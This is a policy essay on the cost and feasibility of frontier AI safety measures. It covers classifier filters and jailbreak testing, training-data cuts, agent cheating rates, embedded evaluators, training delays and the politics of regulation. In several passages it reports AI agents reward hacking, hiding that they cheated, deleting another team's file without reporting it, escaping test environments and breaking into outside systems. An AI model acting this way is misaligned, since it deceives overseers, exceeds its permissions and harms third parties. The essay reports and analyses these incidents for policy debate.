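Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the final version's compute overhead at roughly 1 per cent. This agrees with the table, since 3.5 per cent of the original 23.7 per cent overhead is about 0.8 per cent. For the developer that spends $1 billion a year on running its models, the filter's annual cost falls from $237 million to about $10 million.

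That figure is less general than it looks, because Anthropic calculated it for Claude Opus 4, which is large and expensive to run. The same filter would add about 5 per cent to the cost of running a model that was a fifth as expensive. Part of the saving also came from newer, more efficient classifiers rather than from the two-step design. But a company starting today would have those too, and even 5 per cent is a much weaker reason to refuse than 24 per cent.

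The improvement in refusals is smaller than Anthropic's announcement suggests. The company reports an 87 per cent drop by comparing the new rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 points of 2025. But when the researchers measured an earlier-style system in real use, it refused only 0.073 per cent of requests, and refusals have fallen by about a third from that rate. Few customers would notice refusals at either 0.073 or 0.05 per cent, so they are no longer much of an objection.

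### What 1,700 hours of testing can prove

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and made about 198,000 attempts. They found no universal jailbreak, but they did find one serious flaw, an attack that got detailed answers to most of the eight test questions.

Testers could find no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours even if one exists. If attackers discovered one every 570 hours on average, 1,700 hours would produce about three, and the chance of seeing none would be about 5 per cent. A higher rate is therefore unlikely, but the test does little to rule out lower ones. At one per 1,000 hours, testers would still have found nothing about 18 per cent of the time. Ten people working full time get through 570 hours in about a week and a half, so this bound alone would not reassure a government worried about a well-organised group.

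Even that bound holds only if the hours were independent, each with the same chance of success whatever had happened before, and they almost certainly were not. Testers try similar ideas, and a person's hundredth hour may be less inventive than the first. An expert is also more likely than a beginner to succeed in a given hour. For example, Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that participants in the paid testing programme made 569,000 attempts on the previous version without finding a universal jailbreak, but that experts outside the programme found some, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

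The flaw rates in the table are also based on very few serious flaws. At the earlier system's rate, 198,000 attempts would on average have turned up between three and four. The chance of finding one or none would have been about 12 per cent, so luck could explain the improvement. Anthropic also changed some of the questions and the prizes between rounds. The evidence that the new filter is far cheaper is therefore much better than the evidence that it is stronger, but the argument about feasibility requires only that it be cheaper and about as strong.

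### Who else has such a filter

The published figures are Anthropic's own. Outsiders, including the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and the research group FAR.AI, also attacked the system, but they tested various versions, and Anthropic reported the results. This evidence is stronger than a company's unsupported word but weaker than the EPA's tests of the Hondas, which the agency ran in its own laboratory.

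OpenAI already had a similar system. Cunningham and colleagues cite its documents from 2025, which describe a fast first check for whether a conversation is about biology, followed by a more expensive check. This system predates the January 2026 paper. Two leading frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, had independently decided that they could afford to check in two steps, which makes it harder for a third to say that it cannot.

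Anthropic published its design, so rivals can copy much of it without paying. In Puller's model, this kind of spillover reduces a company's reason to do the research. Anthropic had another reason to do it. Its own policy allowed it to release a model with dangerous knowledge only if its safeguards were good enough, so a cheap filter let the company sell stronger models whatever its competitors did.

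The filter deals only with misuse, and at first it covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's classifiers now also block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. They are not designed to stop a model that acts against its developer's intentions. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported in August 2026 that agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had taken unauthorised actions online during a British evaluation. (An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, for example by running programs or using websites.) A filter for weapons questions would not have caught these actions, because nobody had asked the agents for a weapon.

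### Moonshot removes hacking material

A filter is also of little use once a developer publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter. The developer cannot take the weights back, so it has to build its safeguards into the model itself.

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot tried to limit the hacking skills of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the release would not extend what freely available models could do. Moonshot then compared models on its own test of exploiting real software flaws.

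| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts removed 9.5 points of a 57-point improvement, or about a sixth. The released model is still far better at hacking than the one it replaced, so Moonshot slowed the growth of this ability but did not stop it. One reason may be that K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, and removing material from the later training would not erase what K3 had already learned. Finding flaws in software also draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to improve.

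Moonshot met its own modest standard. K3.1 Pro scored lower than DeepSeek's model, but would have scored higher without the cuts. Still, one company can achieve little alone, because a criminal who wants a free model for hacking can download the one from DeepSeek, which was less careful, and gain at most 4.7 points by doing so.

Moonshot's cuts seem to have done little damage to K3.1 Pro's ordinary programming ability. The model scored 65.7 per cent on a test of AI coding agents, almost level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4. Measuring the damage would require the uncut model's score on the same test.

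Moonshot ran the hacking test itself. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) noted that the announcement was not a technical report and that outsiders could not check the figures until Moonshot released the weights. The weights let outsiders test the 81 per cent figure, but to check the effect of the cuts they would also need the uncut model, which Moonshot had good reason not to publish.

According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, government testers gave the previous model, K3, a score of 32 per cent on the ExploitBench test. In 41 tasks involving flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' programs inside the Chrome browser, K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing. The comparison models that were best at hacking did so in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. The testers also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

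The Decoder suggests an explanation for K3's weakness. An American official had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the answers of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would have included few about hacking. If this hypothesis is right, Anthropic's safeguard accidentally limited Moonshot's model, though the jump to 81 per cent shows that any such limit did not last long.

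Removing hacking material does a little more than prevent misuse, because it also makes a model less able to break into computers without being told to. That matters for Moonshot's models because in August K3 escaped the closed environment where testers were running it and looked up a test's answers online. But removing the material does not make a model any less likely to try to cheat.

### Which developers' agents cheat least

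AI developers train agents partly by rewarding them when an automatic check indicates that they have completed a task. An agent can learn to pass the check without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. A developer could plausibly argue that this kind of training inevitably produces some cheating. On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published a comparison that weakens this argument.

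Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often agents built on 20 models cheated in 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that cheating could mean tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

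Some of the figures below come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
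| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Moonshot and the Chinese company Z.ai were among the worst. Cheating rates differ more among Google's three models than between Google's best model and OpenAI's best, so a low rate does not seem to depend on something only one company knows.

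If a capable agent can do these tasks and cheat in fewer than one run in a hundred, frequent cheating is not inevitable, at least on tasks like these. But competitors cannot tell from a score how OpenAI achieved it or what it cost. They can copy the design in Anthropic's paper on classifiers, but Gray Swan's table gives them only a target. Publishing the scores may still put pressure on the companies at the bottom, as the Japanese government did in 1975 when it published each carmaker's emissions. The results are too recent to show whether it will.

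Gray Swan is a more credible source than a developer testing its own product, and it keeps its test questions private so that they don't end up in training data. However, it is not fully independent of the industry, since it had helped Anthropic test the first classifiers, and its records show a credit to Meta, another AI developer, on the cheating test.

Of the demonstrations so far, this one most directly concerns models acting against their developers' intentions. The tasks are ordinary, but *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the worry that the same habits would do more harm where more is at stake. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. Even at the best rate, a company that gave GPT-6.2 Astra 10,000 such tasks a day could expect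 about 80 cases of cheating daily.

Other tests suggest that the rate depends heavily on the task. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the British government's AI Security Institute gave five leading models cybersecurity problems, all five cheated and most did not acknowledge it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested a simple remedy, telling the models not to cheat. Across 22 models and 23 hacking puzzles, a stern warning reduced cheating from 33 per cent to 8.5 per cent. Eight models still passed some puzzles by cheating, and four cheated more after a warning.

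Those results date from July 2026 and mostly concern older models than the ones at the top of Gray Swan's table. The same month, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. By December, OpenAI's models had the lowest cheating rates of any Gray Swan tested. OpenAI may have made great progress in four months, or Gray Swan's ordinary tasks may be less likely to prompt cheating than a hard hacking test. Running the new models on the July tests would help show which explanation is right.

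## AI companies' voluntary measures and the laws of 2026

California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for frontier developers, and California's legislators relied partly on what the leading companies were already doing. There is little evidence that any lawmaker has cited one AI company as proof that the others could comply. Anthropic tried to supply such proof in autumn 2026 by letting outside evaluators work in its offices, postponing training of its next model by at least six weeks, and promising to wait 14 days before using a new model to help build better ones. However, the most influential opponent of new rules in Washington had never said that such steps were impossible.

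### What legislators did with company practice

California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, requires large developers to report serious incidents and publish the methods they use to manage catastrophic risks. In the law's opening findings, the legislature said that major developers had already made publishing such methods an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough. Legislators thus used the companies' conduct to argue both that the duty was practical to meet and that it had to be mandatory. But they cited the major developers as a group rather than a single firm, and it is much easier to show that a company can publish a document than that it can build a clean engine.

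Anthropic endorsed the bill shortly before it passed, partly because Anthropic and its main rivals already did much of what the bill required. In August 2025, OpenAI asked Governor Gavin Newsom to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI was objecting to duplicate paperwork, a mild form of the cost claim, and did not call the bill impossible to obey.

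A company can hardly claim that it is unable to comply with SB 53, because the law lets each developer design its own safety practices. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi (2026) explains that California trusts companies to choose suitable practices and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check their claims. (Two people who worked on the report have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI.) Under such a law, a company that develops a better safeguard does not tighten the rule for anyone, so it need not fear the ratchet effect. But the disclosures also record what the best companies do, and a later legislature could use that record to write a stricter standard.

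New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 followed California's example. In June 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, complained that the New York bill was too broad and might burden smaller companies. Andrew Gounardes, a sponsor of the bill, replied that it did not apply to them. Anthropic already published a safety framework, so Clark was mainly objecting on other companies' behalf.

The Illinois law goes further and requires annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, describes a pilot that gave the law's supporters a useful precedent. In the pilot, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Illinois enacted its law in July, but it is unclear whether any legislator there mentioned the pilot.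 Sponsors may have cited it in committee or in private. The EPA's use of the Honda tests is better documented than anything in the history of the three laws.

A bipartisan US House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to embed outside evaluators. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported on 15 September that OpenAI supported the bill. Anthropic had promised to admit such evaluators only days earlier, but OpenAI's support may not mean that Anthropic's example was spreading, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing an industry body to test models. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed such a body in July.

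### Evaluators in the office

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. He also called on governments to make other frontier developers do the same. He compared the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

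The work had begun by 15 October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR sent six people, who work in Anthropic's offices using its equipment and internal tools (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)). Anthropic also hired the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators.

METR published its first findings on 5 November in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models had posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's public disagreement on this point shows that it did more than endorse the company's report.

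Readers cannot check much of METR's reasoning, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had the right to remove any confidential information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and say where they depended on the missing evidence. When the EPA tested Honda's cars, by contrast, anyone could compare the emissions figures with the limits.

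The arrangement shows that a developer can let outsiders see its secrets and carry on working. Six extra desks cost a company of Anthropic's size almost nothing. The risk of a leak matters more, and is presumably why Anthropic kept control over what METR publishes. The scale claim is also weak, since six companies could each have a team of this size with only 36 evaluators in total. Finding 36 people with the right skills and no shares in the company they evaluate would be harder than providing the desks, but it should be possible.

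Other companies have followed part of the way. On 29 September, Anthropic and five others, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Anthropic says the signers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that pledge by hiring an auditor for two weeks a year, so signing the accord is a much smaller step than giving a permanent team the same access as an employee. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up one of the accord's terms as "police yourselves". The White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

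Access alone also gives evaluators no power over the company. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change how companies behave unless someone can make the companies fix the problems testers find. METR can publish its disagreement with Anthropic, but it cannot stop Anthropic from training a model.

### Six weeks without pretraining

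On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for a federal law and described steps Anthropic had taken towards them. The most expensive was probably delaying the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as people intend. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no particular incident prompted the decision.

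Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from improving model capabilities to alignment and other safety work (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). It paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), so it gave up some sales as well as some development speed.

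Amodei argued that six weeks is a lot in this industry. He wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, on the discussion site LessWrong). On those figures, the delay uses up 12 to 23 per cent of the lead over China. But Anthropic raised $81 billion from investors 11 days before the announcement, and a company short of money might not survive a delay that Anthropic can easily afford.

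One reader on LessWrong suspected that Anthropic had just finished pretraining one group of models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would be tempted to expose such a public claim if it were a sham. METR's team may be able to say who is right, if Anthropic lets it publish the answer.

OpenAI had already stopped training twice in three months (Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*). The second time, in September, it paused its most powerful models after one of them got around security measures and reached the internet without permission, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. OpenAI was reacting to accidents, whereas Anthropic says it acted before one. The two companies have shown that a leading developer can stop training for a while, though both admit that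 they lose ground to competitors when they do.

The delay may do little to slow AI down. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown, modelled its effect. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. At that rate, each week of delay postpones them by half a day at most. The main reason is that Anthropic's research continues while pretraining is delayed, so most of the ideas for stronger models are still developed on schedule.

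Amodei said the purpose was to improve security and alignment before the next model existed. Six weeks of work by 100 additional people might achieve that even if the industry's timetable hardly changes. The estimate is damaging if the purpose was the broader one of slowing dangerous AI down. The forecasters did not estimate how much safer the model would be.

### Two weeks before a model helps to build the next

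Anthropic's third measure targets the speed of progress more directly. AI models already do a growing share of AI research, so each new model can help produce its successor sooner. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment. He wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

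Lifland expects these waits to do considerably more than the training delay. His figures are medians, with a wide range around each.

| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait, for as long as AI is speeding up its own development | AI that can do all AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait, for as long as AI is speeding up its own development | AI that can do nearly all office work | About 4 weeks |
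| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | AI that can do all AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | AI that can do nearly all office work | 3.5 to 5 months |

The waits have a larger effect because they slow the research itself and apply again with each new model. But the last two rows assume that the wait would apply to every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. A law limited to models with much greater capabilities would let a company make many small improvements instead.

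There is no technical obstacle to leaving a model unused for two weeks. Anthropic can demonstrate that a company will keep a promise to do so even when the model would help its research more than the ones it already uses. It has not had time to demonstrate this yet, and outsiders could not confirm it without people inside the company, which is one reason the evaluators matter. Keeping the promise means up to two weeks of slower research for each such model.

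OpenAI responded the same day with a different idea. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards for stronger models and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. In early December there was no sign that Google or anyone else had adopted a similar wait or training delay.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers and ran White House AI policy until March, thinks the companies want rules that serve themselves. In response to the September proposals, he said that Anthropic and OpenAI were the frontier and could slow down whenever they liked (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He said they should stop asking the government to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and to create an approval process that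 would override product liability. Axios reported in December that he had called Amodei's second plan "regulatory capture", a term for rules that benefit the companies they are supposed to control.

Some of Trump's opponents have a similar worry. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) calls the president foolish for thinking that AI needs no regulation, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

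Past cases partly support both men. DuPont backed a treaty from which it expected to profit, and Detroit's carmakers used an agreement to cooperate on smog devices as a reason not to compete. Amodei's September plan included coordination that he admitted was legally difficult and would need government support. Unlike the carmakers, who held back a safety device, the AI companies are proposing to hold back the dangerous product. But an agreement on speed among three or four rivals could easily grow into an agreement on prices. A law that set the same waiting period for everyone would achieve the purpose without a private agreement.

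In his November proposal, Amodei concedes most of what Sacks wanted on liability. He wrote that obeying a safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that a federal law should leave states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these passages with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Unlike Sacks, Amodei thinks the fear of lawsuits is not enough by itself.

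Some rules would raise rivals' costs more than others. An audit costs roughly the same for a large company as for a small one. If it cost $5 million a year, that would be 0.01 per cent of revenue for a company earning $50 billion and 1 per cent for one earning $500 million. The charge of capture therefore has some force against compulsory audits, though the state laws reduce the problem by applying their main duties only to large developers. The charge has much less force against the waiting period, which would bind whichever company had the most capable model. Anthropic is asking for the waiting period, which would often hold it back because it is at or near the front.

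### Rules that the companies already meet

Safety advocates complain that companies propose rules they already meet. That is a fair description of three of the five elements of Amodei's plan, since Anthropic already publishes risk assessments, pays for outside testing and has evaluators in its offices. The other two go beyond its current practice. The proposed wait is four to six times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted, and the plan would also give the government power to block dangerous training or releases, which a company cannot impose on itself.

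A rule that the leading firm already meets can still be worth having. American standards for toxic air pollution, for example, usually require little of the best plants but make the others catch up. Such a rule improves safety only to the extent that other firms lag behind, though. METR's pilot suggests that four of the largest developers could accept compulsory evaluators without much difficulty, so a requirement would mainly affect companies that have never let any in.

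Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, has a deeper objection to Amodei's hope for a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that responsible practices are possible and competition pushes other companies to copy them. He considers Anthropic's idea of the top "woefully inadequate", and points out that the company also speeds up the race to build more powerful AI. On this view, copying Anthropic would make the industry somewhat more careful but not safe. Whether he is right depends on how dangerous the next models are, and showing that a practice is feasible does not establish that.

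AI companies' internal practices also differ from their public ones. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September that developers often run their newest models without the usual safeguards. Gioino notes that Anthropic's models lacked the monitoring and filters of the public versions when they broke into three companies' systems during tests, and that OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off in the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. A test of hacking skill has to let the model try to hack, which justifies turning off a filter that blocks requests, but not turning off the monitoring. Cost can hardly have been Anthropic's reason for leaving safeguards off, since by then it had a filter that added only about 1 per cent to its computing costs. Even a company that invents a cheap safeguard may therefore fail to use it where the law doesn't require it.

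### The resistance that is left

It is hard to argue that the measures in these laws and proposals are technically impossible, since companies can publish risk assessments, admit evaluators and leave a model unused for two weeks. That objection still applies to a more ambitious rule that would require a developer to prove it can control a system far more capable than people are. Lifland's group does not expect anyone to learn how to do this with high confidence within a year or two. Amodei believes AI can be built safely. Nobody can settle the disagreement with a test today, because such a system does not exist.

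Cost is a weak objection to filters and evaluators but a serious one to long delays. Anthropic has not said how much revenue it will lose by delaying new models. If Congress wanted to require such delays, it would learn more from that figure than from another safety paper.

The scale claim takes a different form for AI. In 1973 the car industry could not build enough clean engines. AI companies can copy software almost instantly, but they lack people and methods for judging whether a model is safe. After METR moved in, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, observed that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Lifland wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, but accepts that its decisions would involve disputed judgements because the science of risk assessment is so immature.

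The main remaining argument is about competition. A law resolves this among American companies by binding them all, but it does not apply abroad. Amodei wrote in November that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Of the reasons he gave, only this one concerns feasibility. The others, that AI will bring great benefits and that companies can build it safely, are reasons a pause would be undesirable.

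No company, including Anthropic, can refute that claim by its own conduct, because the claim is about what others would do. If Anthropic stopped for a year, it would show only that a company can stop for a year, and Chinese developers might use the time to catch up. Relevant evidence would have to come from governments, such as an agreement with China and a way to check that both sides kept it. Lifland's group proposes pausing first, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating. If the talks failed, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without falling behind. Amodei also wants talks with China, but would keep building in the meantime. So far the two governments have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but much less than a treaty limiting the speed of AI development.

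The ozone treaty solved the same problem for CFC producers by binding them everywhere. But governments could measure CFCs in tonnes, and there is not yet an equally simple way to measure AI research.

### Why a cheap method might change votes

Suppose one developer published a method that made its agents far less likely to act against instructions but used 1 per cent more computing power. The best argument that this would matter is that rivals could copy the method in months, without a new factory and, if the inventor claimed no patent, without a royalty. So officials would not face the shortage that stopped Ruckelshaus or the monopoly that worried the CPSC. The findings in California's SB 53 also show that legislators are willing to cite what companies already do as a reason for a law.

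The method would also put pressure on companies before any vote. Amodei says he asks new employees to tell the firms they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that after a few of these messages the firms nearly always take more interest in the practice. He has a stake in believing his strategy works, but the claim is plausible because companies compete hard for researchers. State disclosure laws would also help, because journalists could check each developer's published framework for the method and ask why it was missing.

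Political conditions may be favourable, since Lotz expects power in Washington to shift soon and notes that calls for new restrictions are growing. A congressman who already wants a law could present the method at a hearing and ask every other developer why they had not adopted it, and at least one would probably say they planned to do so soon.

### Why it might not

The counterargument is that the important opponents do not object on grounds of feasibility. Sacks told the companies to go ahead and slow down, so he evidently believes they can. He told CBS News that concern about AI was "becoming a panic", and he thinks developers should be responsible for safety themselves (CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). A cheaper method gives him no reason to change his mind, and may even help his case, because a company that can make its product safe for 1 per cent has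 little excuse to wait for the government to force it.

The AI executives calling for regulation are also unpopular. When the heads of the leading companies called for regulation in September, neither Trump nor Congress hurried to act (PBS News, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, 2026). Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that by late October politicians had come to see AI executives as a serious liability. A company that argues against its own interest should be more credible, but not to people who assume it has a hidden motive.

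A demonstration that a safety law can be met cheaply may help it pass, depending on why members oppose it. In a hypothetical chamber of 100 members, 44 support the law. Ten oppose it because they think it would cost too much, 16 because they fear losing to China and 30 because they think the danger is exaggerated. The demonstration can persuade only the first ten. If cost was the real objection for six of them, the law gets 50 votes, one short of a majority. If it was for all ten, the law passes with 54. A demonstration can therefore decide a close vote, but it cannot get a law passed if most members oppose it for other reasons.

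Companies might also adopt the method voluntarily, and opponents of regulation would then call a law unnecessary. Carmakers kept their voluntary promise on automatic braking, and the stricter federal standard that followed is still in dispute. The White House accord could also reduce support for compulsory audits if it satisfies politicians who might otherwise have voted for them.

The sceptical argument is stronger for federal votes as long as Trump can veto a bill and people who think like Sacks advise him. It is less convincing for the courts. Sacks wants product liability to discipline AI companies, and in such cases a cheap safeguard can be powerful evidence. Carlos Osorio won his case over a table saw partly because another company had shown that a saw could stop on touching skin. A developer that left out a 1 per cent safeguard would have to explain that choice to a jury. Constantin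 writes that strict liability will cover standalone software in Europe from 9 December 2026. Someone harmed there will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. A rival's cheap and effective safeguard would help to show what a sound product looks like.
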